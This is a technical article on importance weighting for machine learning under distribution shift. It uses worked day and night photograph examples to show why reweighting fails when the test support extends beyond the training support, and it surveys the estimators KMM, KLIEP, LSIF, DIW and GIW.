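# Importance weighting under support shift: why reweighting fails when test inputs never occur in training

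## Distribution shift and how reweighting corrects it

Importance weighting is a statistical method for learning from one population to predict well in another. It weights each training example by the ratio of how common it is in the second population to how common it is in the first. The method comes from importance sampling, a technique for computing an average under one probability distribution from samples of a different one. In machine learning, it corrects for differences between a model's training data and the data the model later handles. The correction is exact only if everything that can occur in use can also occur in training.

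A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest one equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the error rate; training mostly uses smoother substitutes, because an optimiser cannot follow a loss that jumps. To train a classifier is to adjust f until its average loss over a set of labelled examples is as small as possible. What its builder cares about, though, is the loss on future examples. Write p_tr for the training distribution, from which the training examples come, and p_te for the test distribution, from which the later ones come. The average loss over the test distribution is the test risk:

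R(f) = E_te[ℓ(f(x), y)]

If p_tr and p_te are the same, the average training loss of any fixed f is an unbiased estimate of R(f), and as the training set grows, the classifier with the lowest training loss converges to the one with the lowest test risk. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews this standard theory. Under distribution shift, p_tr and p_te differ, and neither guarantee holds in general.

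### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift often has mundane causes. A car company may collect its training footage in good weather and sell cars that people drive in bad weather. In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, Huang, Smola and colleagues give the example of a model for diagnosing breast cancer. Most women who come to a screening are middle-aged and have probably had another screening within the past three years, so the sample is skewed toward middle age and has very few cancers compared with the general population.

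Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same, as when a test set has a different mix of photographs but the correct label for any given photograph is unchanged. Under class-prior shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, as when a disease is rarer among patients than in the training sample. Joint shift is the general case, in which any part of p(x, y) may change. It includes label noise, where some training labels are wrong.

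### The weighting identity

Suppose that 80% of training photographs show day scenes and 20% show night scenes, while the two are equally common at test time. Day photographs have the same distribution in both sets, as do night photographs. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of day photographs and 30% of night photographs.

| | Share in training | Share in testing | Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
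| Day | 80% | 50% | 5% | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| Night | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |

Suppose a model has a 5% error rate on one group, which makes up 80% of the training data and 50% of the test data, and a 30% error rate on a second group, which makes up the rest. Its training error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, well below its test error of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. Each group's importance weight is its share of the test data divided by its share of the training data, which gives 0.625 for the first group and 2.5 for the second. Weighting the training errors this way gives an average of 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 17.5%, which matches the test error without using any test labels.

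This works for any loss and any classifier. Let w(x, y) = p_te(x, y) / p_tr(x, y) be the importance weight. Then, integrating over all pairs of input and label,

R(f) = ∫ ℓ · p_te = ∫ ℓ · (p_te / p_tr) · p_tr = E_tr[w · ℓ]

The right-hand side is the reweighted objective, J(f). Only the middle step, which multiplies and divides by p_tr, needs an assumption, namely that p_tr is positive wherever p_te is. More precisely, any set of examples with zero training probability must also have zero test probability. This condition is called coverage, or absolute continuity in mathematics. Huang and colleagues state the same identity "provided that" the support of the test distribution (the set of examples where its density is positive) lies inside the support of the training distribution. When coverage fails, J(f) omits part of the test risk.

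Reweighting can also change which classifier training selects. Suppose a second classifier misclassifies 8% of day photographs and 20% of night photographs. Its unweighted training error is 10.4%, compared with 10% for the first classifier, so ordinary training would reject it. Its weighted error, which equals its error at test time, is 14%, compared with 17.5% for the first, so weighted training would select it.

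### Estimating the weights

In the photograph example the shares were known, but usually we have only samples from p_tr and p_te. Under covariate shift, the weight reduces to p_te(x) / p_tr(x), so unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate it. Under class-prior shift, the weight is the ratio of class frequencies, so estimating it takes little more than counting. Joint shift requires a validation set, here a small labelled sample from the test distribution.

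Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing them works badly because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a small error in the training density, which is the denominator, can produce an enormous weight. The problem gets worse in high dimensions. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues drew 100 training points and 1,000 test points from two bell-shaped distributions whose centres were one unit apart, and raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 20. The error from dividing the estimated densities climbed steeply, while the error of methods that estimated the ratio directly stayed lower when they were set up well. Three direct methods matter here, and all of them recover the weights 0.625 and 2.5 in the photograph example.

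Kernel mean matching (KMM), the method of Huang and colleagues, maps every input x to a long vector of features Φ(x) and looks for weights that make the weighted average of the training vectors equal to the plain average of the test vectors:

minimise ‖ (1/n_tr) Σ w_i Φ(x_i) − (1/n_te) Σ Φ(x′_j) ‖², with 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and the average of the w_i within ε of one

Here x_i are the training inputs, x′_j the test inputs, and B a cap on any single weight. For a rich enough feature map and unlimited data, the solution is exactly the density ratio, again provided that coverage holds. The condition on the average is there because the weighted training distribution has to be a probability distribution, so setting ℓ = 1 in the identity gives E_tr[w] = 1. The tolerance ε allows for the small error in a finite-sample average. Huang and colleagues' experimental setting gives a tolerance of 0.9 for 100 examples,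 which hardly constrains the average. In the photograph example, a single feature is enough, equal to 1 for night and 0 for day. Its test average is 0.5 and its weighted training average is 0.2 × w_night, so w_night = 2.5. The average weight must be one, so 0.8 × w_day + 0.5 = 1, and w_day = 0.625.

The second method is KLIEP, short for Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, which Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in the paper with the bell-shaped distributions. It models the weight as a function ŵ(x), a sum of simple bumps with non-negative coefficients. Multiplying p_tr by ŵ gives an estimate of p_te, and KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, from p_te to that estimate. Only one term of the divergence depends on ŵ, and the procedure comes down to this:

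maximise the average of log ŵ over the test inputs, with the average of ŵ over the training inputs equal to one

Without the constraint, the objective would have no maximum, since doubling every weight raises it. Maximising 0.5 log w_day + 0.5 log w_night subject to 0.8 w_day + 0.2 w_night = 1 gives w_day = 0.625 and w_night = 2.5.

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) is the work of Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*. It minimises the squared distance between ŵ and the true weight, which sounds impossible when nobody knows the true weight. Expanding the square solves the problem:

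½ E_tr[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_tr[ŵ²] − E_te[ŵ] + a constant

The weighting identity turns the cross term E_tr[ŵ · w] into E_te[ŵ], so the unknown w appears only in the constant, and sample averages can estimate the other two terms. LSIF imposes no condition on the average weight, but for the photographs, minimising ½(0.8 w_day² + 0.2 w_night²) − 0.5 w_day − 0.5 w_night still gives the correct average. A variant, uLSIF, also drops the requirement that the coefficients be non-negative while solving, then sets any negative ones to zero. It is fast because it only has to solve a system of linear equations.

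The methods differ in how they can be tuned. All three depend on a kernel width, roughly the distance at which two inputs count as similar. Checking the final classifier on held-out training data is not a reliable way to choose this width, because that check is misleading under shift. KMM yields weights only at the training points, so they can't be scored on fresh data, whereas KLIEP and LSIF yield a function that can be scored on held-out samples. This difference mattered in Sugiyama and colleagues' tests on nine benchmark datasets. With unweighted training as 1.00, average test error was 0.94 for KLIEP, 1.07 for the divide-two-densities approach, and 0.98 to 1.20 for KMM, depending on the width. KLIEP's 6% improvement is modest, and badly chosen weights gave higher error than no weighting.

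### Deep networks and dynamic importance weighting

These methods were developed when datasets were small and models were simple, and they break down on images. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu et al., 2020) explains why. Under joint shift, the weight depends on both the input and the label, so estimating it is no easier than classifying the input. If classification needs a deep network, so does weight estimation. But density-ratio methods are hard to run on deep networks directly, partly because the constraint on the average weight involves the whole training set, while deep networks train on one mini-batch at a time (a small random portion of the data).

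A natural solution is to estimate the weights from the features that a trained classifier computes in its inner layers. Fang and colleagues prove that the density ratio of the features equals that of the original examples if the transformation from examples to features is fixed, deterministic and invertible. Invertibility is the hardest of these conditions to meet. If two examples with different weights have the same features, the estimator cannot give them different weights, so the features must come from a reasonably good classifier. But training such a classifier requires good weights, which makes the problem circular. Static importance weighting trains a network without weights and then computes the weights once from its features, so the bias of the unweighted training carries over to the weights.

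Dynamic importance weighting (DIW), their solution, alternates the two jobs inside every mini-batch. In the version that they recommend, each round goes as follows.

1. Run the current network on a mini-batch of training examples and a mini-batch of validation examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example in both.
3. Use KMM to find weights, averaging about one, that bring the training losses into line with the validation losses.
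4. Multiply each training loss by its weight and average the results.
5. Update the network on that weighted average, holding the weights fixed.

Each round improves the network a little, which improves the next round's weights a little. A second version replaces the losses in steps 2 and 3 with the outputs of a hidden layer, splits the mini-batch by class, matches each class separately and multiplies the resulting weights by the ratio of class frequencies. This leaves few examples per class to match, and on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, there are too few for it to work at all.

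One number per example, its current loss, is enough to compute the weights. Suppose the network's loss is 0.2 on each day photograph and 1.0 on each night photograph, and the average loss is 0.36 in training and 0.6 in validation. Matching the two sets of losses gives the high-loss photographs a weight of 2.5 and the others 0.625, although the procedure has no information about which photographs show night scenes. Label noise has the opposite effect, because mislabelled training examples have high losses that the clean validation set lacks, so their weights fall towards zero. Two examples with the same loss get the same weight even if their true density ratios differ. Fang and colleagues accept this because any of the many sets of weights that match the losses at a given moment will do for the next update, and the following round computes new ones.

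They tested the method on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset after giving 40% of the training labels a random wrong class and keeping 1,000 correctly labelled images for validation. Coverage holds in this experiment, since every image can still appear with its true label. Accuracy was 44.3% with KMM on the raw images, 76.4% with static weights computed from the losses of a pretrained network, and 80.4% with DIW. Most of the gain therefore came from using the network's outputs to compute the weights, and alternating between weight estimation and training added another four points.

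A different experiment compared estimated weights with the true ones on clothing images, with some classes 100 times rarer than others in training. DIW's estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.45, against 1.10 for KMM on raw images. Accuracy differed little, at 84.0% with DIW, 83.5% with no weights and 83.3% with the true weights.

DIW is slow because step 3 fully solves an optimisation problem in every mini-batch, usually on the CPU while the network runs on the GPU. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* that an exact solution is unnecessary, since the next network update makes it obsolete. Their version, ADIW, stores the latest weight of every training example. When an example comes up again, ADIW starts from that weight, typically takes one gradient step towards a better match, and projects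 the result back onto the allowed weights, all on the GPU. Training time per pass over the data fell by about 20–75% on small datasets and by more than 95% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 40% of the ImageNet labels corrupted, unweighted training reached 57.7% accuracy and the best ADIW variant reached 65.9%. The original DIW was too slow to finish.

ADIW can also use KLIEP, LSIF or a fourth distance instead of KMM, and the choice matters when validation data are scarce. When the validation set for noisy CIFAR-10 was cut from 1,000 images to 10, DIW's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 61.0%, while that of ADIW with KLIEP fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%. Both methods still need the coverage condition to hold.

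### Why the model's flexibility matters

In the photograph example, one classifier is better by day and the other by night. If some available classifier were the best possible on both, any positive weights would select it. This is the intuition behind a result in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). The density ratio is the best weight for large samples when the model is misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true rule. If the model can express the true rule, it is best not to weight.

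Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in training and testing, so the expected loss of f at a given input x is also the same. Training and test risk are different averages of this loss over x, so a function that minimises it at every x minimises every such average. For the logarithmic loss, the gap in expected loss at x between any other function and the true one is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative, as Tian (2024) shows in the slides of *Lecture 3*.

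A toy problem that Huang and colleagues took from Shimodaira illustrates the misspecified case. The true rule is y = −x + x³ plus noise, and the model is a straight line. Training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, while test inputs follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. For normally distributed inputs, the slope of the best line is the average slope of the curve, −1 + 3E[x²], which is +0.5 in training and −0.73 in testing. An unweighted fit with plenty of data therefore has the wrong sign of slope for the test inputs, and more data from the training distribution will not help. Weighting corrects the sign. A cubic model would need no weights, since it would learn the same curve from either distribution.

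Weighting makes the fit less precise when the model is correct. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, study least-squares fits that raise each weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). If the model is correct, all of these fits estimate the same coefficients, and a few large weights only add noise. The largest weights arise where the training density is close to zero, so *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) replaces the plain ratio with a more stable one.

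In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) argue that using a very flexible model does not remove the need for weights. Such a model has a huge variance when fitted to a limited sample, so in practice one must choose a model that is complex enough but not too complex. The usual tool is cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out training data, and under covariate shift those scores need weights too. This argument is reasonable for the small datasets of 2008, and it fits the results of Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009), who found that KMM helped most, and most reliably, when the learned model was simpler than the data might suggest. It is weaker for modern networks, which are flexible enough to fit almost any training set and often predict well anyway.

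Shimodaira's result, however, concerns covariate shift. Under label noise, p(y|x) differs between training and testing, and a network flexible enough to fit anything will also fit the wrong labels. Such a network still needs weights, and DIW and ADIW made their largest gains under label noise.

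## The four relations between training and test support

The weighting identity is exact only under coverage. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses this condition to sort distribution shifts into four cases by comparing the training support with the test support. If the two are equal, or if the training support is wider, reweighting recovers the test risk. If the test support is wider, or if the two overlap only in part, the reweighted objective is always too small. The sorting depends on how support is defined, and the two common definitions can give different results.

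### What support means

Fang and colleagues define support as the set of points where the density is positive. A density can change at a single point without changing any probability, so they count two supports as different only if the difference between them has non-zero probability. The two densities must also be defined using the same reference measure, which assigns sizes to sets. Length or volume works for most continuous distributions. The average of the training and test distributions always works, since a set with zero probability under the average has zero probability under both.

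Mathematicians more often use a topological definition, as do Chen and Xia (2026) in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. A point belongs to the closed support of a distribution if every open neighbourhood of it has positive probability. For the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the definitions can disagree only at the end points, which have probability zero. But the training and test distributions can have the same closed support even when coverage fails completely.

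Suppose the fractions between 0 and 1 are listed as q₁, q₂, q₃, and so on. The training distribution gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, while the test distribution is uniform on [0, 1]. Every interval in [0, 1] contains a fraction and so has positive training probability. The closed training support is therefore all of [0, 1], the same as the closed test support. But the uniform distribution gives each single number probability zero, and because the fractions can be listed, it gives all of them together probability zero. A test input is therefore irrational with probability one, and the training distribution never produces an irrational number. With the average of the two distributions as the reference measure, the positive-density supports are correctly disjoint.

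The failure can also occur when the training distribution has an ordinary density. If q₁, q₂, … list the fractions in [0, 1], then intervals of length 1/4 around q₁, 1/8 around q₂, and so on contain all of them but have a total length of at most 1/2. A training distribution that is uniform over the parts of these intervals inside [0, 1] has closed support [0, 1], but a test input drawn uniformly from [0, 1] falls outside the intervals at least half the time.

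Comparing closed supports can still establish that coverage fails. If the test support contains a point outside the closed training support, that point has a neighbourhood with zero training probability and positive test probability. Chen and Xia prove that when the test support extends beyond the training support, the average over test inputs of a training conditional probability such as p_tr(y|x) is arbitrary. The training distribution fixes p_tr(y|x) only up to sets of training probability zero, and in this case such a set has positive test probability.

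Covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) is the same in training and test. Where the training density is zero, p_tr(y|x) is undefined, so one can always set it equal to p_te(y|x). The assumption is therefore always true there and gives no information about the labels.

Some researchers require more than coverage. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) requires the training density to be at least a fixed ε > 0 everywhere on the test support, and describes importance weighting as inapplicable without modification if no such ε exists. This is stricter than necessary. In Shimodaira's toy problem, where both input distributions are normal, the training density approaches zero in the tails, so no ε works. But the test distribution is narrower, so its density approaches zero faster, and the weight never exceeds about 3.6. The ε condition guards against enormous weights,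 which can occur even with full coverage when some test inputs are rare in training.

### Inputs and pairs of input and label

Under joint shift, the weights apply to pairs (x, y), so coverage also applies to pairs. A pair can be uncovered because the input never occurs in training, or because it occurs but never with that label.

A missing subclass is the usual example of an absent input. Fang and colleagues illustrate it in their slides with the cat family, which includes tigers, ocelots, pumas and caracals as well as domestic cats. A training set for recognising the family may lack whole species, such as pumas, even if it has many photographs labelled "cat family". It then covers the label but not all the inputs that belong to it.

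If the classes look different, as cats and lorries do, leaving a class out of training also leaves out its inputs. If they overlap, it may not. For example, a classifier might diagnose a disease from one blood reading, where both healthy and sick patients can have any reading. A training set from a clinic with no sick patients contains every possible reading, so its input support is complete, but it has no pairs with the label "sick", such as "reading 140, sick".

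Since p_tr(x) = 0 implies p_tr(x, y) = 0 for every label, an uncovered input always means uncovered pairs. The converse holds under covariate shift, where p_tr(x, y) = p_tr(x) · p(y|x), so a pair with positive test density and zero training density must have p_tr(x) = 0. Checking the inputs is therefore enough under covariate shift but not under joint shift. Fang and colleagues consider it very rare for the support of pairs to change while the support of inputs stays the same, which is plausible for photographs but less so for blood readings.

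Label noise can also either preserve or break coverage. Random noise, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, preserves it. If annotators always mislabelled one class, the training set would still contain every image but no correct image-label pairs from that class.

### The four cases

Let S_tr and S_te be the training and test supports over pairs. The four cases of Fang and colleagues are these:

- Equal supports: S_tr = S_te.
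- Wider training support: S_tr contains S_te and something more.
- Wider test support: S_te contains S_tr and something more.
- Partial overlap: the two share some pairs, and each also has pairs that the other lacks.

The photograph example can show all four relations if we change only the training mixture. The test photographs and the classifier are the same as before. The classifier's error rates are 5% by day and 30% by night, so the test error R is 17.5% in every case. Some training mixtures include photographs taken in fog, which never occur at test time.

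| Relation | Training photographs | True weights | Covered share α | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal supports | 80% day, 20% night | day 0.625, night 2.5 | 1 | 17.5% |
| Wider training support | 50% day, 25% night, 25% fog | day 1, night 2, fog 0 | 1 | 17.5% |
| Wider test support | 100% day | day 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Partial overlap | 75% day, 25% fog | day 0.67, fog 0 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| No overlap | 100% fog | fog 0 | 0 | 0% |

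The covered part consists of the pairs in both supports, which Fang and colleagues call "in-training". The covered share α is the test probability of this part. Here it is the proportion of test photographs whose kind also occurs in training. Fog photographs get a weight of zero, so they take up part of the training set but do not bias the result.

The last row is a fifth relation, in which the training and test inputs occupy separate regions. The four cases leave it out because partial overlap requires a common element. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) addresses only this relation, where a model has to predict in a region with zero training density. J is then zero for every classifier, so minimising it cannot favour one over another.

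It is hard to tell from data which relation holds, because support is a property of a distribution, and two finite samples from the same continuous distribution will almost surely have no point in common. Fang and colleagues note that two-sample tests are little help because they detect any difference between distributions, including a change in frequencies alone. They believe that wider test support and partial overlap are now the more common cases because of biases in data collection. This is credible, though their evidence is a set of examples and not a survey.

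### How much the reweighted objective leaves out

The proof splits the test distribution into its covered part and its uncovered part, the pairs that have positive test density and zero training density. Every test pair belongs to exactly one of the two, so the test risk is a sum:

R(f) = ∫_covered ℓ · p_te + ∫_uncovered ℓ · p_te

The reweighted objective is an average over the training distribution, so its integral runs only over pairs with p_tr > 0. There the weight is well defined, and the training density cancels:

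J(f) = ∫_{p_tr > 0} ℓ · (p_te / p_tr) · p_tr = ∫_{p_tr > 0} ℓ · p_te = ∫_covered ℓ · p_te

The last step holds because p_te is zero on any training pair that never occurs at test time, such as the fog photographs. Comparing the two lines gives

R(f) = J(f) + (1 − α) · E_te[ℓ | uncovered]

If the training and test supports are equal, or the training support is wider, there is no uncovered part, so α = 1 and J(f) = R(f) for every classifier. If the test support is wider, or the two supports only partially overlap, α < 1 and J(f) is lower than R(f) by the test loss on the uncovered part. The weight p_te / p_tr is undefined there because its denominator is zero. No training example comes from the uncovered part, so the computation never fails, and nothing in an ordinary training run shows that a term is missing.

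In the day-only row of the table, J = 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%. The missing term is 0.5 × 30% = 15%, and the two add up to the true 17.5%. For an error rate, the average loss on the uncovered part lies between 0 and 1, so R lies between J and J + (1 − α), which here is 2.5% to 52.5%.

Fang and colleagues state the result as a strict inequality, J(f) < R(f) for every f, which requires the loss to be positive everywhere. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for deep classifiers, meets this condition as long as the network's outputs are finite. The error rate does not, because a classifier that is right on all the uncovered examples has zero loss there, so J(f) = R(f) despite the missing coverage.

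The same result holds in off-policy evaluation, but with a different sign and different consequences. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study systems such as film recommenders, which choose an action for each user and record a reward for that action only. They use logs from an old rule for choosing actions, the logging policy, to evaluate a new rule, the target policy. Each logged reward is weighted by the action's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. If the logging policy never takes some of the actions that the target policy takes, the expected error of the weighted average is minus the target policy's expected reward from those actions. Such actions are common with a large catalogue, because a logging policy may recommend only a small percentage of the films.

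Leaving out a term counts it as zero, and whether zero is a good or bad score depends on the reward scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, every uncovered action gets the worst possible score, and learning avoids those actions. If they run from −1 to 0, every uncovered action gets the best possible score. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, a good policy has an average reward of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices are uncovered and each earns −1, they contribute −0.6 to its average. The weighted estimate includes only the remaining −0.1, so the bad policy ties with the good one no matter how much data there is. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, moving rewards from the 0-to-1 scale to the −1-to-0 scale greatly reduced the accuracy of plain weighting.

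This problem does not affect classifiers. A policy can increase its uncovered share because it chooses its own actions, but a classifier has no influence on which photographs occur at test time. Adding a constant c to every loss therefore raises J by the same amount, cα, for every classifier and leaves their ranking unchanged.

### The average weight

Setting ℓ = 1 in the formula for J gives the average true weight:

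E_tr[w] = ∫_covered p_te = α

In the table, the average weight is 1 in the first two rows, 0.5 in the day-only row and 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5 in the partial-overlap row. When the test support is wider and missing support is the only change, the training distribution is the covered part of the test distribution, rescaled to add up to one. So p_tr = p_te / α, and every weight equals α. With partial overlap, the covered pairs have a different constant weight, such as the 0.67 for day photographs, and only the average equals α.

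Sachdeva and colleagues prove the same fact for logged actions and use it to measure coverage. The logging system records the probability of each action it takes, so the weights are known exactly, and one minus their average estimates the uncovered share. They checked this with a target policy that picks actions uniformly at random and several logging policies with different gaps in support. The sum of the average weight and the uncovered share approached one as the data grew.

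The weights for photographs are unknown and have to be estimated. KMM, DIW and KLIEP do this while holding the average weight at or near one. Fang and colleagues derive this constraint from coverage in the 2020 paper that introduced DIW. When coverage fails, the true weights no longer average one, so the estimator has to add a total weight of 1 − α to the covered examples to satisfy the constraint. In the day-only example, all the training photographs are day photographs, so they get a weight of 1 instead of the true 0.5, and the reweighted error is 5%.

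This 5% is the classifier's error on day photographs. More generally, dividing all the true weights by α turns J into the average test loss on the covered part. That average is correct for the covered part alone, and here it is still far from 17.5%. Dividing by α also doesn't affect training, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change which classifier has the lowest weighted loss. Generalised importance weighting (GIW), which Fang and colleagues propose in the 2023 paper, multiplies the loss on the covered part by an estimate of α and adds the missing term from labelled test data.

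Uneven excess is worse than uniform excess, and the estimator determines how the excess spreads. KLIEP's weight function is a sum of smooth bumps centred on test inputs. A bump centred on an uncovered input reaches only the nearest training inputs, so they get most of the excess. If the function could take any value at any input, maximising the average of log ŵ under KLIEP's constraint would give ŵ = w/α on the covered part, which is harmless for training because it scales every weight equally.

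The weights from KMM depend on how similar covered and uncovered inputs look. Suppose all day photographs share one feature vector and all night photographs share another, both of length one, with inner product k. Without the constraint on the average weight, the best match gives day photographs a weight of (1 + k)/2. This equals the true weight of 0.5 if the features separate day from night completely, and rises to 1 as the two become indistinguishable. With the constraint, the weight cannot fall below 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. A loose tolerance therefore does less damage here than a tight one, contrary to the usual reason for having the constraint.

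LSIF has no such constraint. In the day-only example, day photographs contribute ½w_day² − 0.5 w_day to its objective, which is minimized at the correct weight, 0.5. Night photographs contribute only −0.5 w_night, because the quadratic term comes from the training data, which contains no night photographs. This contribution falls without limit as w_night grows, unless a large enough penalty on the coefficients stops it. With smooth bumps, a very large weight on night inputs also raises the weights of the day photographs that most resemble them.

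The version of DIW that matches losses has a different way of misplacing the excess. Say that 90% of day photographs have a loss of 0.1, the other 10% are hard and have a loss of 1.1, and every night photograph has a loss of 1.0. The average loss is 0.2 in training and 0.6 in validation. Two weights that average one and reproduce the validation loss must satisfy

0.9 w_easy + 0.1 w_hard = 1 and 0.09 w_easy + 0.11 w_hard = 0.6

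The solution gives easy day photographs a weight of about 0.56 and hard ones a weight of 5, although the true weight is 0.5 for both. It uses the hard day photographs in place of the missing night photographs because their losses are similar, even if nothing else about them is. Real kernel matching compares whole distributions of losses, not only averages, but it still reweights the same training examples.

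### Whether a wrong objective selects a wrong classifier

A gap between J and R makes J a bad estimate of the test risk, but minimising J may still give a good classifier. Fang and colleagues separate these two issues with two definitions from research on label noise. An objective J is risk-consistent if J(f) = R(f) for every classifier f. It is classifier-consistent if J and R have the same minimisers over all measurable functions, which in practice means all conceivable classifiers. Risk consistency implies classifier consistency. The reverse is false because an objective equal to R/2 or R² has the same minimisers as R but generally differs from R.

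The theorem that J(f) < R(f) therefore proves only that reweighting is risk-inconsistent when coverage fails. The choice of classifier depends on whether the missing term differs between classifiers, as it does in the photograph example. The alternative classifier from the earlier comparison has a lower test error than the original, 14% against 17.5%, but a higher error on day photographs, 8% against 5%. With only day photographs in training, J is 2.5% for the original classifier and 4% for the alternative, so reweighting selects the original, which has the higher test error. No single weight on day photographs can reverse this order.

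Under covariate shift, if the choice is among all functions, every minimiser of J makes the best possible prediction at every covered input. J does not depend on predictions at uncovered inputs, so its minimisers can predict anything there, while the minimisers of R must make the best possible prediction there too. The literal definition of classifier consistency is therefore not met whenever a positive share of test inputs is uncovered and the prediction on them affects the loss.

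Classifier consistency can hold if the inputs are covered and only some pairs are missing. In the clinic example, the training data contain no sick patients. If 10% of test patients are sick and healthy patients are the majority at every blood reading, the classifier with the lowest test error rate always answers "healthy". It is also the only minimiser of J, because J counts only healthy patients wrongly labelled as sick. For this classifier, J is 0 but R is 10%, so reweighting is classifier-consistent but risk-inconsistent. If sick patients were the majority at high readings, the minimisers of J and R would differ.

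Fang and colleagues study the question with a toy problem. Points lie in four unit squares arranged two by two, with gaps of 0.1 between neighbours. Each square contains either only red points or only blue points. Training points come only from the two left-hand squares, and test points come equally from all four. The problem has two versions, which differ only in the colours of the right-hand squares.

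| | Left-hand squares (training and test) | Right-hand squares (test only) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching version | red above blue | red above blue |
| Reversed version | red above blue | blue above red |

This is a case of wider test support, with α = 0.5. The test density is 1/4 in each square and the training density is 1/2 in each left-hand square, so the true weight is 1/2 at every training point. Fang and colleagues trained DIW on 200 training points and four validation points, one in each square. In the matching version, it classified the test points very well and beat a model trained on the four validation points alone. In the reversed version, it swapped the two classes on the right. Their analysis gives reweighting a test accuracy of 50% in this version, and DIW did worse than the four-point model.

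They conclude that reweighting is classifier-consistent in the matching version and classifier-inconsistent in the reversed one. But the weight is the constant 1/2, so J is half the ordinary training risk, and perfect reweighting is the same as no reweighting. J is minimised by every function that is right on the left-hand squares, whatever colours it assigns on the right. The two versions have the same training distribution and true weights, so they have the same set of minimisers of J. This set includes the best classifier for each version, but it differs from the set of minimisers of R in both.

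The verdicts differ because of an assumption in a footnote, that the classifier extends what it has learned to the rest of the test support in the simplest manner. Fang and colleagues take this to mean that a straight boundary between red and blue continues to the right. Under that assumption, a horizontal line labels every point correctly in the matching version and mislabels the whole right-hand side in the reversed one. The classifier therefore succeeds in the matching version because a guess about extrapolation is correct, and it would do equally well without weights. The assumption is also slightly too weak for the conclusion, because a straight line through the gap between the left-hand squares can tilt by 0.1 over the width of a square. The most tilted line would mislabel about 6% of one of the right-hand squares in the matching version, or 1.5% of all test points.

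The 50% accuracy in the reversed version is, in the paper's words, "as poor as random guessing", but the errors are distributed differently. Random guessing is right half the time in every square, whereas the horizontal line is right on every point on the left and wrong on every point on the right. If a fixed classifier is perfect on the left and has accuracy a on the right in the matching version, its accuracy on the right in the reversed version is 1 − a. Its overall accuracies in the two versions therefore add up to 150%, so a perfect score in one means 50% in the other.

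The four validation points distinguish the versions because two of them show the colours on the right. However, DIW uses them only to choose weights for the training points, which are all on the left. Positive weights cannot change which colour is correct in either left-hand square or add a label on the right. GIW also trains directly on the two right-hand validation points, and it classified both versions well.

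## What must be assumed or added to correct for uncovered inputs

In the reversed version of the four-square problem, dynamic importance weighting had no training examples on the right, so better weights would not have helped. More generally, when a positive share of test inputs is uncovered, no method that uses only labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs can guarantee a low test error.

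### The impossibility argument

Suppose that every input has one correct label out of two, and that a set A of inputs has zero training probability and test probability 1 − α.

1. All labelled examples come from the training distribution, so with probability one none of them lies in A.
2. Take any labelling rule. A second rule can give the same labels outside A and the opposite label everywhere in A.
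3. The two rules produce the same distribution of training data. They also produce the same distribution of unlabelled test inputs.
4. Any method, even a randomised one, therefore behaves in the same way under both rules.
5. Each prediction on an input in A is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The error rates on A under the two rules add up to 100%, so under at least one of them the expected test error is at least (1 − α)/2.

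When the training set contains only day photographs, half of the test photographs are uncovered, and this minimum is 25%. More training data cannot lower it. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) describe learning under arbitrary covariate shift as impossible in general, because the training and test distributions may not overlap.

The conclusion can be avoided only if one of the argument's steps fails. Step 1 fails if labelled test data from A are available. An assumption about how labels extend beyond the training support can exclude one of the two rules in step 2. Step 5 does not apply to a classifier that may decline to answer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a study of systems that learn by imitating demonstrations, similarly concludes that a guarantee for arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or allowing the system not to act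 in some situations.

Both rules satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because p_tr(y|x) is undefined on A and can take either rule's values there. The assumption therefore doesn't determine how labels extend to A.

### Two representations that look equally good

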